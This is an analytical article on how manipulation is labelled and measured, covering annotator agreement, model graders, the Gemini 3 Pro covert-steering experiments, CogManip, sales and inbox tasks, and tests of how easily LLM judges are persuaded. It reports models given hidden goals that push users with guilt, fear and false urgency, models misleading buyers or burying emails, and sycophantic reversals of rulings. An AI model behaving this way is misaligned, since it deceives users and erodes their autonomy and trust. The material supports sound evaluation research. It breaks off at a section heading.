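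Agreement looks better for the courtroom conversations in LegalCon. Sheshanarayana and colleagues report a kappa of 0.68 for whether there was manipulation and 0.59 for who the main manipulator was. For techniques, they report 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can handle lists. But these figures come from a check of only 100 conversations, made after the main labelling, and the labellers were the researchers. People who have worked out a list of techniques together will probably apply it more consistently than strangers would.

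Students agreed less about the web videos in ReaMent (Gao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.52), even though they had to match at least 85% of a sample of MentalManip's unanimous labels to qualify. Such a test screens out both careless applicants and people with a different idea of manipulation.

The kappa for the *Survivor* conversations was 0.43. The students told Khanna and colleagues that anger and shaming were fairly easy to label, while accusation, denial and feigned innocence were hard. That makes sense, because a denial is manipulative only if it is false, and a transcript may not show whether it is. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) used trained native speakers, who still found red herrings hard to label in complex debates, where a change of subject can seem relevant. Readers could disagree for the same reason about the tenant's remark that her baby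 was in hospital.

Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *IMPACTeen*, asked more detailed questions about 1,021 short texts, most of which showed someone trying to influence a teenager. A language model wrote the texts and people edited them. A teenager (aged 18 or 19), a parent, a teacher, a psychologist and a communication expert labelled each one. The figures are versions of kappa:

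| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Did the target give in? | 0.91 |
| How strongly did the target resist? | 0.68 |
| How clearly is influence present? | 0.41 |
| How openly did the influencer express an intention? | 0.30 |
| How serious could the consequences be? | 0.14 |

People agreed far more about what the target did than about the influencer's intention. In one text, a mother tells her son Kuba that nobody will take him seriously if he dresses in ripped jeans. A teenage labeller and a communication expert both answered that she expressed her intention openly, but the teenager wrote that she wanted to make him conform and stop expressing himself through clothes, while the expert wrote that she wanted him to take better care of his appearance. The expert added that Kuba was using an influence technique too, by claiming that everyone wears ripped jeans.

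The 0.91 is partly a result of leaving out hard cases. About 45% of labellers' answers to that question were "hard to assess", and the calculation excluded those answers.

### What happens to disputed cases

Researchers do something similar when they test models only on dialogues that everyone labelled the same way. With three solved examples, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was 72% on MentalManip's consensus labels and 67% on its majority labels. Nearly three-quarters of the majority set is unanimous, so these figures imply that the model matched the majority on only about 53% of the split dialogues. Always answering yes would have scored 74% on them. (The estimate is rough because the two sets had separate random test samples.)

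A consensus set is a fair test of whether a model gets clear cases right, but a poor guide to how it would do in use, because lawyers and parents will ask about hard cases too. ReaMent's consensus set leaves out a third of the dialogues. Sheshanarayana and colleagues don't report how many courtroom conversations they dropped for lack of a majority.

Unanimity among three people is also limited evidence that readers in general agree. If 70% of all readers would call a dialogue manipulative, three readers chosen at random will all give the same answer 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³). With five readers, that falls to 17%.

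Majority labels keep the disputed cases but treat a 2–1 vote like a 3–0 vote. Another option is to record the share of votes for each answer and score a model on how well it predicts those shares. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, describes competitions that do this with the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares. If two readers out of three said yes and a model predicted that 90% would, the gap is about 0.233 for each answer, and the distance is about 0.47.

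The share of readers who vote yes is the best of the three options for manipulation, but it needs more than three readers. If the public is evenly divided on a dialogue, three readers will still all vote the same way a quarter of the time. The share of yes votes also doesn't measure how manipulative a speaker is, since everyone might agree that a remark is mildly manipulative.

Vote shares don't show why people disagreed. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) found that some people apply a label more broadly than others, and that people draw the boundaries between particular categories differently. Wang and colleagues noticed that some of their students had a higher threshold for calling something manipulative. A 2–1 vote could therefore come from one student with a high threshold or from real doubt about what a line meant, and researchers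 can tell which only if they keep each person's answers.

### How much of the disagreement is error

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and as signal when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found both in labels for political text in Setswana, a southern African language. Labellers confused "negative" with "neutral" at a steady rate, as one would expect if the text was ambiguous. In later batches they began to confuse all the labels, which the study attributes partly to inattention.

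MentalManip's student annotators reported that long sessions made them too quick to see manipulation. Some also recognised scenes from films such as *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Students who knew the plot would have known the character's intentions, so some disagreements may have arisen because the students had different information.

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), the 25 people who labelled the teenage scenarios repeated their first 30 texts after labelling about 175 others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with each other about techniques was about 0.32, and their agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.44. Much of the disagreement between people may therefore come from people labelling inconsistently, though some of the changes could reflect learning. The annotators became more confident during the project, but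 their agreement with each other barely changed.

### Who should label

Lay readers are suitable judges of how a jury would react, but specialists may agree with each other more. Markiewicz and colleagues found that agreement about techniques was 0.40 among psychologists and communication experts, compared with 0.29 among teenagers, parents and teachers. Shared training could explain the experts' higher agreement even if their judgments are wrong. In a small sample at Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues found that experts agreed more with a model grader than with lay readers, though agreement with both was low.

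Lawyers know what normally happens in cross-examination, so they are the best people to ask whether a question was unusual or broke the rules. But they may have got used to tactics that would shock an outsider.

The target knows some things that no reader does. The tenant could say whether she came to doubt her memory of the walls or just gave up. But if the influence was hidden, she may be less likely than others to notice it. The speaker usually knows most about the intent, but has the strongest reason to lie about it and may not understand their own motives, like the woman who gives her relatives guilt-inducing presents. None of the main datasets has labels from the speakers or their targets.

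Giving each question to the people who can answer it would make more sense than looking for one ideal group. Their backgrounds matter too. *What Majority Labels Hide* cites evidence that people's beliefs and identities can shape what they find offensive. The same is probably true of manipulation, since families and cultures differ over how much guilt it is acceptable for a parent to use. Seventeen students are too few to test this.

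### Does disagreement show that models can't do it?

It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. Models often disagree with people's labels of manipulation.
2. When a model disagrees with the labels, the labels are right.
3. So models are often wrong about manipulation.
4. A grader that is often wrong about manipulation can't assess it.
5. So models can't assess manipulation.

The first premise is true of most of the models that researchers have tested with instructions alone, but the direction of the disagreement varies. GPT-5 Chat flagged far more of the web dialogues as manipulative than the labellers did, including most of the non-manipulative ones. Gao and colleagues also tested it on LegalCon, where their scores imply that it flagged far fewer conversations than the labellers did, missing 69 of the 127 manipulative ones and wrongly flagging only 4 of the 81 others.

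The second premise is plausible for the web dialogues, because three readers agreed on each label. It is much less plausible for LegalCon, because its list of techniques covers so much ordinary advocacy. GPT-5 Chat may have missed manipulation in those 69 conversations, or it may have classified such advocacy as non-manipulative, as many lawyers would.

A model that errs where people agree has a worse problem than one that takes a side where they disagree, but both can get the same overall score. Suppose readers agree on 70 dialogues out of 100 and split on the other 30. Model A matches all 70 unanimous labels and 10 of the 30 majority labels, while model B matches 50 unanimous labels and all 30 majority labels. Both score 80%, but model B got 20 undisputed cases wrong, whereas model A sided with a minority of readers 20 times. Taking sides can still be a fault, because a model that always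 sided with readers who trust judges would be biased even if none of its answers were plainly wrong.

The fourth premise would also disqualify people, since pairs of MentalManip's students disagreed on nearly one dialogue in five. GPT-4 Turbo did much worse, with a kappa of 0.26 even on unanimous labels, which is a good reason not to rely on it but doesn't apply to every model. After Gao and colleagues trained the small MiniCPM3-4B for the task, it matched 190 of 208 LegalCon labels, a kappa of about 0.81.

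The labellers' kappa with each other was only 0.68, so agreement between people evidently does not limit how closely a model can match their labels. If 80% of readers would call a dialogue manipulative, two random readers will agree about it 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that answers yes will match 80% of readers. A model can therefore match people better than they match each other by learning the usual answer. It could also do so by learning the labellers' quirks or, in LegalCon, by recognising which conversations came from television.

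In *Annotating the Annotators*, Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) studied a project to label persuasion techniques and found that agreement between annotators was not enough to show that the labels were correct. They recommend expert oversight and regular audits.

Models tested so far without training on labelled examples often fail to match readers' judgments of manipulation, even in cases the readers found clear.

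### Evidence from outside the text

Shen and colleagues had the chatbot's secret instructions as evidence of intent and measured changes in belief as evidence of effect. Neither kind of evidence depends on a reader's impression of the conversation. The researchers also had people check a sample of conversations to confirm that the chatbot had pursued its hidden aim.

Instructions still don't settle whether the label should be "manipulative". Some of the hidden aims were meant to benefit the user, and secretly steering people for their own good counts as manipulation under the hidden-influence account but not under MentalManip's definition. A chatbot instructed to promote something could also do so by giving honest reasons.

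The teenage scenarios allow a similar check on readers. Szczęsny and colleagues had a model write the scenarios, told it which influence technique to use, and published those instructions. Other researchers could therefore measure how often each group of labellers found the planted technique, though they would need to account for the later editing and any techniques the model added.

To study courtroom questioning, researchers could stage mock hearings. A witness would first visit a room whose walls the researchers had photographed. The lawyer questioning her would receive sealed instructions either to find out what she remembered or to make her doubt it, whether or not it was true. Lay readers, psychologists, practising lawyers and models would then read the transcript and guess which instructions the lawyer had received, and the witness would guess too. If the practising lawyers could tell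 and the models couldn't, the models would be missing something in the transcript. If only the witness could tell, the transcript probably left out the clues she relied on.

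## Using models to measure manipulation by AI systems

An AI persuader often already has something like the sealed instructions in that mock hearing. A company that deploys a chatbot usually gives it a system prompt, a set of instructions that users don't see. Researchers can also write the prompt themselves and give the chatbot a goal it must not reveal, as Shen and colleagues did.

Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot that follows such a prompt intends anything, but researchers can measure manipulation without settling that. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) treats manipulation as a property of a model's outputs and makes no claims about the model's intentions or beliefs. A chatbot can also pursue a covert goal honestly, so measuring manipulation requires examining how it tried to persuade people. When there are thousands of replies, researchers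 usually give this job to a model grader.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Each of the 10,101 participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the subject.

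The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions. In explicit steering, they gave Gemini a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use particular manipulative cues. In non-explicit steering, they gave it the covert goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. Participants in these two groups chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges. The third group read information cards that favoured one side.

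Participants could then act on their opinions. After discussing whether the police should use live facial recognition, for example, a British participant could sign a petition and donate part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a small real bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they compared two supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

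The table shows the percentage of people who moved in the direction the chatbot or the cards favoured, calculated from the published counts and odds ratios. "Strengthened" means that people who already leaned that way, or were neutral, moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. "Switched" means that people who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint.

| Subject | Outcome | Cards | Gemini, non-explicit steering | Gemini, explicit steering |
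|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| | Switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| | Committed money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| | Switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| | Committed money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| | Switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| | Committed money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini changed more opinions than the cards did on policy and finance. This doesn't show how much of the change was due to manipulation, because a chatbot can also change opinions by answering questions and explaining things, which cards can't do. The cards in the health studies, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were also much more convincing than the cards about funds, and this made Gemini's effect on health look smaller by comparison.

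Results from one country did not reliably predict results in another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, participants in India were more likely to commit to an action, but fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A study that measured only beliefs would have missed part of the effect.

### More cues did not reliably mean more effect

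A model grader checked Gemini's replies in the policy studies for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making people doubt the information around them, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

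The 8.8% is not an estimate of how often Gemini manipulates ordinary users, because Gemini had a covert goal in that condition too. A closer estimate comes from synthetic conversations in which another model played the participant. When the researchers told Gemini only to help that participant reach a decision, the grader found cues in 1.9% of replies. (The rates in the steered synthetic conversations were 64.5% and 22.3%, about twice as high as with real people, so simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones when estimating propensity.)

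In conversations about policy, explicit steering more than tripled the rate of cues but made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes. This is the study's best evidence that the number of cues doesn't predict their effect. In the health studies, however, explicit steering persuaded 55% of opponents to switch, compared with 41% for non-explicit steering, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The grader didn't score the health conversations, so nobody knows whether the cues caused the difference. Participants also rated the explicitly steered chatbot as more knowledgeable about health, which could explain the difference just as well.

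Individual cues had mixed associations with the outcomes. Participants were less likely to shift in the direction Gemini promoted when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on outside information. Gemini may have used fear and guilt mostly on people who were already resisting, so the correlations don't show that these appeals backfire. Akbulut and colleagues present the correlations as exploratory and did not correct them for the number of tests.

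### Why the same grader scored 95% and 57%

All the cue rates depend on the grader, which Akbulut and colleagues first tested on clear examples of replies with and without each cue. Between two and five university professors who study manipulation, persuasion or related subjects had labelled each example. The grader's accuracy was 0.948, with a precision of 0.928 and a recall of 0.938.

They then built a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the grader had flagged, up to 100 for each cue. It included many borderline cases and no obvious negatives. Two people, apparently not experts, labelled each reply using written definitions and examples. Against their labels, the updated grader's accuracy was 0.573 and its precision was 0.699. Precision covers only the grader's yes answers, while accuracy covers both yes and no, so the labellers must have agreed with about 70% of its yes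 answers and fewer than 57% of its no answers. On hard cases, the grader often answered no for replies that the labellers considered manipulative.

The harder examples explain part of the drop, but the labels also came from a different kind of reader. In the small sample of hard replies that experts also labelled, the experts' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.15 with the grader and −0.046 with the lay readers. Experts might therefore have agreed with the grader on some of its apparent errors. But an alpha of 0.15 is very low, so the experts' labels don't show that the grader was right.

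Part of the difficulty comes from how the cues are defined. By the study's definition, an appeal to fear involves "exaggerating real dangers or fabricating new ones". Suppose Gemini tells a participant that facial recognition has put innocent people in jail. One of the information cards made the same point and referred to documented cases. Whether the remark is an appeal to fear depends on how often this happens and how Gemini describes it, and a grader can't judge that from the tone of the reply. Identifying false promises and unfair blame also requires facts from outside the conversation.

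The hard set also can't reveal cues that both versions missed, because it contains only replies that an earlier version had flagged. Suppose 30% of the flags in the non-explicit condition were wrong and 5% of the unflagged replies contained a cue. The true rate would then be about 10.7% (0.7 × 8.8% + 0.05 × 91.2%), and over two-fifths of the replies with cues would have gone unnoticed. To rule this out, people would need to read a random sample of the unflagged replies.

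The grader's error rate on the clear set is also an unreliable guide to its error rate in ordinary conversation. Judging by its scores on that set, the grader wrongly flagged a cue in about 5% of the examples that lacked it. At that rate, eight independent checks would flag nearly a third of harmless replies for at least one cue. Yet the grader flagged only 1.9% of replies in the synthetic conversations where Gemini was just helping, so its false-alarm rate there must have been far lower. Because a grader's error rate depends on the cases it is grading, Akbulut and colleagues, who had validated theirs only on policy conversations, didn't use it to report cue rates for finance or health.

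### What other graders see

Gemini's grader worked from the conversation. Other researchers have given their graders a good deal more, or less.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as assistants in 1,000 scenarios, such as one where someone close to retirement chooses between safe deposits and riskier investments. GPT-4o played the user. The assistant's prompt gave it a hidden target and a description of the user's weaknesses, and required it to write a private analysis of its strategy before each reply. GPT-4o also graded the assistant, using both the replies and the private analyses to score 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10.

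In this study, the prompt asked the assistant to write down in its private reasoning how it would pursue its target next, so a grader looking for signs of planning was bound to find some. This weakens what would otherwise seem ideal evidence of a speaker's aims, of a kind no court has. The grader's instructions also encouraged high scores. Under these instructions, a single extra sentence of empathy or a seemingly neutral suggestion counts as manipulation if the assistant planned it, and the grader must not give a zero "lightly".

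One result suggests that this made the grader too suspicious. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and for making the user dependent fell, but its scores for tactical deception and for hiding its aims behind apparent neutrality rose. Yue and colleagues suggest that the model's wording had become more cautious. The grader may also have mistaken real neutrality for feigned neutrality.

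Fourteen trained annotators scored 1,680 of the dialogues, with two annotators per dialogue. Their scores correlated with the grader's at 0.46, so the grader's scores account for about a fifth of the variation in theirs. The researchers first put everyone's scores on a common scale, because some annotators gave totals from 0 to 120 while most of the grader's fell between 20 and 40. The comparison therefore shows that the annotators and the grader ranked the dialogues somewhat alike, but not whether the average totals of four models, all above 30, were too high.

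Yue and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.89 between an assistant's manipulation score and the user's resistance. This is weak evidence that the manipulation worked. The same grader gave both scores in the same reading, and the prompt for the simulated user set a 30% to 60% chance of wavering whenever the assistant hit one of the user's weaknesses.

Zaman and colleagues used fixed rules instead of a model grader for their main measures. They tested six models on six tasks, with 13,590 scenarios in all. In the sales task, the model plays a seller and has a record of the product's real features and known defects. A scripted buyer asks five factual questions, and a program checks each answer against the record. In the inbox task, the model sorts 20 emails for a manager, while a hidden instruction discourages it from passing on messages about a certain topic. A program measures how much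 more often the model buries those messages than others.

A fixed rule avoids the risk that an eloquent answer will sway a model grader, but it can detect only what its designers have specified and recorded. A guilt trip made up of true statements would therefore pass the sales test. Rules are also less reliable when they have to interpret free discussion. Zaman and colleagues built a classifier to identify which candidate each remark in a committee discussion supported, but dropped it because it matched hand-made labels only 76.9% of the time, below the 85% minimum they had set in advance.

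They then ranked the models from most to least manipulative on each of the first five tasks. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, which is close to zero. The model ranked most manipulative in the debate task was ranked least manipulative in the selling task. With only six models, each correlation is very imprecise, and the tasks measure quite different things. One task scores the share of tokens a player withholds from a common pool, which is selfish but not necessarily manipulative. Still, the results don't support using a single score to predict how manipulative a model will be across different tasks.

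*DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) uses a much narrower grading task. Its dataset has 401 user requests, each with a harmful reply, a safe alternative and an expert's explanation. Experts in AI safety, psychology and ethics labelled the type of harm, with a kappa of 0.68. Six models classified each harmful reply as safe or unsafe and identified the type of harm. Their average accuracy was highest for physical harm, at 84%, and lowest for harm to autonomy, such as deceptive or coercive persuasion, at about 71%.

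This is the type of harm closest to manipulation, so the gap is worrying. But the models classified only the harmful replies, so the published scores don't measure how often a model would flag a safe reply as harmful. Asif and colleagues already have a safe alternative for every request, so they could measure this by running the same test on those.

### Predicting a change of belief

Shen and colleagues found that existing manipulation prompts barely track how far people's beliefs move, so they asked models to predict the movement directly. Each model read a conversation between a participant and a chatbot, the statement the participant had rated, and the participant's rating before the conversation. It then predicted the rating afterwards.

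The four models tested could predict to some extent whose ratings would move more. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46, far higher than for the manipulation prompts. The models were poor at predicting how far ratings would move. Participants' ratings moved by about 16 points on average, so always predicting no change would have given an average error of about 16 points. GPT-4o did best, with an average error of 14.3 points. The other three models had average errors of 15.6 to 16.6 points, no real improvement on predicting no change.

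Giving the models demographic details and personality scores didn't consistently improve their predictions. They predicted belief change most accurately when the chatbot had a harmful hidden incentive and personal information about the user, and least accurately when it had the same information but a well-meaning incentive. Shen and colleagues suspect that the harmful strategies were more obvious. If so, a model used as a grader would be least useful for detecting the effects of subtle steering.

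Predicting belief change is also a different task from detecting manipulation, so the results of these studies can't be compared as if they were scores on one test:

| Study | Who the AI tried to influence | What the grader had | What it judged | Check against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Real people | The conversation | Whether each of eight cues was present | 0.948 accuracy on clear cases, 0.573 on hard ones |
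| Yue and colleagues | GPT-4o | The conversation and the AI's private analysis | Strength of 15 strategies | Correlation of 0.46 |
| Zaman and colleagues | Mostly other models | Recorded facts and fixed rules | False claims and other actions | One classifier failed and was dropped |
| Asif and colleagues | Nobody | A request and one harmful reply | Safe or unsafe, and type of harm | Expert labels, but no test for false alarms |
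| Shen and colleagues | Real people | The conversation and the earlier belief | The later belief | Participants' own ratings |

### Telling the grader what role the AI has

Akbulut and colleagues told participants in the finance studies that they were trying out an AI investment platform, but had instructed its chatbot to promote a particular fund. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with the statement that the chatbot's main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves. The average was 3.8 out of 5 under both kinds of steering. Many participants apparently thought the chatbot was advising them rather than promoting a fund. In the health studies, where the chatbot was less persuasive, the average was below 3.

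The same words can be ordinary salesmanship or a betrayal of trust, depending on what the user thinks the AI is there to do. For example, a chatbot might say, "For someone in your position, the innovation fund is the sensible choice," about a fund that could lose a quarter of its value in a bad year.

| The AI's role, as the user understands it | What the user can expect | What would suggest manipulation |
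|---|---|---|
| Independent adviser | A recommendation based on the user's interests | A hidden instruction to promote the fund, or silence about the possible loss |
| Seller's assistant | A pitch for the fund, but truthful answers to direct questions | Dodging a question about losses, or inventing a deadline |
| Advocate in a debate about investing | One side of the argument | Made-up figures, or playing on the user's fear of poverty in old age |

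The role in the system prompt may differ from the one the user sees. If a business tells the model that it is a seller but presents it to customers as an adviser, the grader should apply an adviser's standard, because customers reasonably believe they are talking to an adviser. A short note above the conversation could give the grader this context: "The website describes this assistant as independent. The company has instructed it to recommend the innovation fund, and the user doesn't know this."

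A note telling the grader about a chatbot's hidden goal may lead it to find tactics where there are none. To check for this, researchers can have the grader score every conversation in two separate sessions, once without the note and once with it. They can also attach the same note to some conversations in which the chatbot had no hidden goal. If the note raises those scores just as much, the grader is reacting to the note rather than to the chatbot's behavior.

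Tests should vary the facts of the case as well as the role. In the sales task, product quality had over three times as much influence as instructions about honesty on how often models misled the buyer. A seller with a good product has little to hide, so a test that used only good products would make almost any model look honest.

### Keeping process and effect apart

Akbulut and colleagues treat the use of manipulative cues as a harm in itself, whether or not the cues work, because it fails to respect a person's ability to decide. That is one reason to score cues and belief change separately. Another is that a chatbot might mislead people very effectively without using any of the listed cues.

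Separating the effect of manipulation from that of persuasion requires better comparisons than a set of cards. A useful addition would be a chatbot that openly states its goal and uses only accurate reasons. If the covert chatbot changed more minds than the open one, the likely cause would be secrecy or manipulative methods. A neutral chatbot with no goal would show how much people change their minds just from talking a subject through.

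Researchers would need to check the grader again for each subject, and probably for each country, since people's views of what separates a fair warning from a scare tactic may vary. Each check should include hard cases, obvious negatives and a random sample of replies the grader didn't flag. Researchers should also report experts' and lay readers' labels separately.

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes process from effect. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with either the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made. A separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation also covers both objective and effect. A regulator that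 can show the effect therefore doesn't have to prove the objective, although the word "purposefully" may still raise some question of intent.

Akbulut and colleagues point out that these bans apply only when the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Their experiment couldn't test for such harm, because inflicting it on participants would be unethical, so they measured smaller changes. A system prompt can be good evidence of the objective, and a grader can help identify the technique. But neither a high rate of cues nor a large change in belief would be enough to show that a company had broken the law.

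### What developers measure before release

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk, alongside cyberattacks, AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Google DeepMind (2026) says studies like the one by Akbulut and colleagues are the foundation for its manipulation tests, including those on Gemini 3 Pro. The company watches for models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, classes harmful manipulation as misuse.

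Anthropic tests whether its models can run influence campaigns and describes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. For Claude Mythos 5.1, it tested a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. This version scored within the range associated with the company's second-tier threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy to distinguish strong models from one another, and because the targets were simulated. *CogManip* shows that a simulated user's willingness to give in can depend on how its prompt is written.

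Anthropic reports that on an updated version of the test, the helpful-only Claude Opus 5 remained well below the level needed to run a campaign by itself, and the fully trained model refused to take part. The refusal matters for ordinary customers, and the helpful-only result indicates what might happen if someone removed the model's safeguards.

These tests mainly measure what a person could do with a model, rather than how the model treats the person using it. Another Anthropic system card covers the two separately, with influence campaigns under misuse and an audit of the model's own behaviour that includes whether it misleads users. A model could be useless for running a propaganda campaign and still make lonely users feel guilty for ending a conversation, so a low score on the first kind of test is weak evidence that a model doesn't manipulate its users.

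## Whether a model that hears arguments is itself too easily persuaded

A model that grades a lawyer's questions or a chatbot's sales pitch may itself be persuaded by what it reads. That isn't always a fault. In a hearing over a tenant's deposit, dated photographs of the walls should influence the judge, but a more eloquent version of the same argument should not.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) describes a tension in deciding cases. Courts have to hear both sides, which would be pointless if arguments could never change the outcome. But the decision should still be the judge's own and shouldn't depend on which party had the more skilful advocate.

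### Recognising persuasion and resisting it

A person can recognise a persuasive tactic without resisting it, meaning they identify it in what someone says but still let it change their decision. Janice, for example, might realise that her father is guilt-tripping her and cancel her holiday anyway. A model can also resist a tactic without recognising it, for instance because it didn't follow the argument.

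Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found a gap of this kind in six recent models. The models did tasks such as picking the best deal from online listings that included a scam, while GPT-5 offered suggestions. They succeeded about 70% of the time on their own, and bad advice cut that by 41 percentage points. Yet when asked to rate the suggested step from −1 (harmful to the goal) to 1 (ideal), the models gave bad suggestions an average of −0.47 and good ones 0.54.

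Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models could evaluate advice but didn't because they trusted the adviser too much. That is plausible, but the ratings are averages, so the models may have misjudged the particular suggestions that misled them. The study also used only 24 tasks, and rating a suggestion as harmful isn't quite the same as recognising the tactic used to promote it.

Knowing a subject doesn't guarantee that people will resist persuasion about it either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), expertise in physics, logic or probability did not make people harder to persuade about that subject, but being inclined to think hard did.

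To link recognition of manipulation with resistance to it, researchers would need to measure both in the same model on the same texts. They could have a grader estimate how likely it is that the tenant remembers the walls correctly, first from a neutral summary of the evidence and then from the transcript with the lawyer's questions. In a separate session, the grader would classify whether the lawyer was manipulating her. If its estimate moved less on the transcripts where it detected a tactic, the two abilities would be correlated. To test whether recognition causes resistance, the researchers could point out the tactic in a random half of the transcripts and check whether the estimate moved less in that half.

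### Fifteen cases that divided the courts

Suttle and Lillis wanted legal questions with no agreed answer, so they chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented. Five came from the US Courts of Appeals, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case and was instructed to be honest and faithful to the facts. Another model, the decider, then read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, and chose a winner. The two arguments always came from different advocates. The researchers tested 20 deciders in about 24,000 trials. Some deciders were the same model with more or less reasoning.

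Their measure of persuadability relies on the random assignment of advocates to sides. If a decider ignored the arguments, each advocate would win about half the time, whatever the merits of the cases. For two advocates who win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of *n* trials against each other:

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

Suppose advocate A beats B in 75 trials out of 100. The decider's persuadability for that pair is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25, which is how far A's win rate is above 50%. The maximum is 0.5. For a whole group of advocates, Suttle and Lillis add up the differences in wins for all the pairs and divide by twice the total number of trials. If A also beats C by 60 to 40, and B and C split their trials evenly, the group figure is (50 + 20 + 0) / 600, or about 0.12.

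Low scores on this measure are slightly inflated. The formula counts the size of each difference but not its direction, so random variation always adds to the total. With around 100 trials per pair, as in this experiment, a decider unaffected by the arguments would score about 0.04 on average, not zero.

### What moved the deciders

The group figures ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the better advocate in a pair typically won 58% to 70% of the time. Every decider's result was statistically significant. In the most uneven pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the better advocate won 63% to 91% of the time.

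Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests. In one, they repeated the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. In the other, the decider first ruled without hearing any arguments, then read a single argument by GPT-5.1 for the side it had ruled against. It read this argument once in a new session and once in the same conversation as its first ruling. The table shows some of the deciders.

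| Decider | Wins by the better advocate, most uneven pairing | Winner changed when order was reversed | Ruling changed by one opposing argument, new session | Ruling changed by one opposing argument, first ruling shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last three columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
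| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 82% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72% | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5 nano looks the most independent in the first column probably because it couldn't tell which of two arguments was better, so neither advocate gained much of an advantage. It changed the winner in 58% of the reversed trials, about what tossing a coin would produce, and gave way to a single argument most of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's fairly low score is better evidence of independence, because the model usually kept to its own view when it heard only the other side.

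Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its ruling 11% of the time when it read the opposing argument in a new session, but 55% of the time when the same argument came as a reply to its first ruling. Suttle and Lillis suspect the cause is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which has less scope when two advocates disagree and the user takes neither side.

Some of the changes after reversing the order may be random variation between runs. With no arguments to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual ruling 92% of the time. Two identical runs could therefore disagree up to 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), which is more than the 11% in the table. Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual ruling 97% of the time, so this randomness would explain at most 6 of its 18 points. Running each prompt twice with the same arguments in the same order would have been a better control.

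Reasoning didn't have a consistent effect on how easily models were persuaded. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that models resisted one-sided persuasion much better with reasoning switched on. In Suttle and Lillis's one-sided tests, the version with more reasoning was less persuadable in only 19 of 30 comparisons, and when there were two advocates, several small models became more persuadable with more reasoning. A model has to understand both arguments before the better one can sway it, so becoming more persuadable can be an improvement for a weak model.

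### Legal content or rhetorical form

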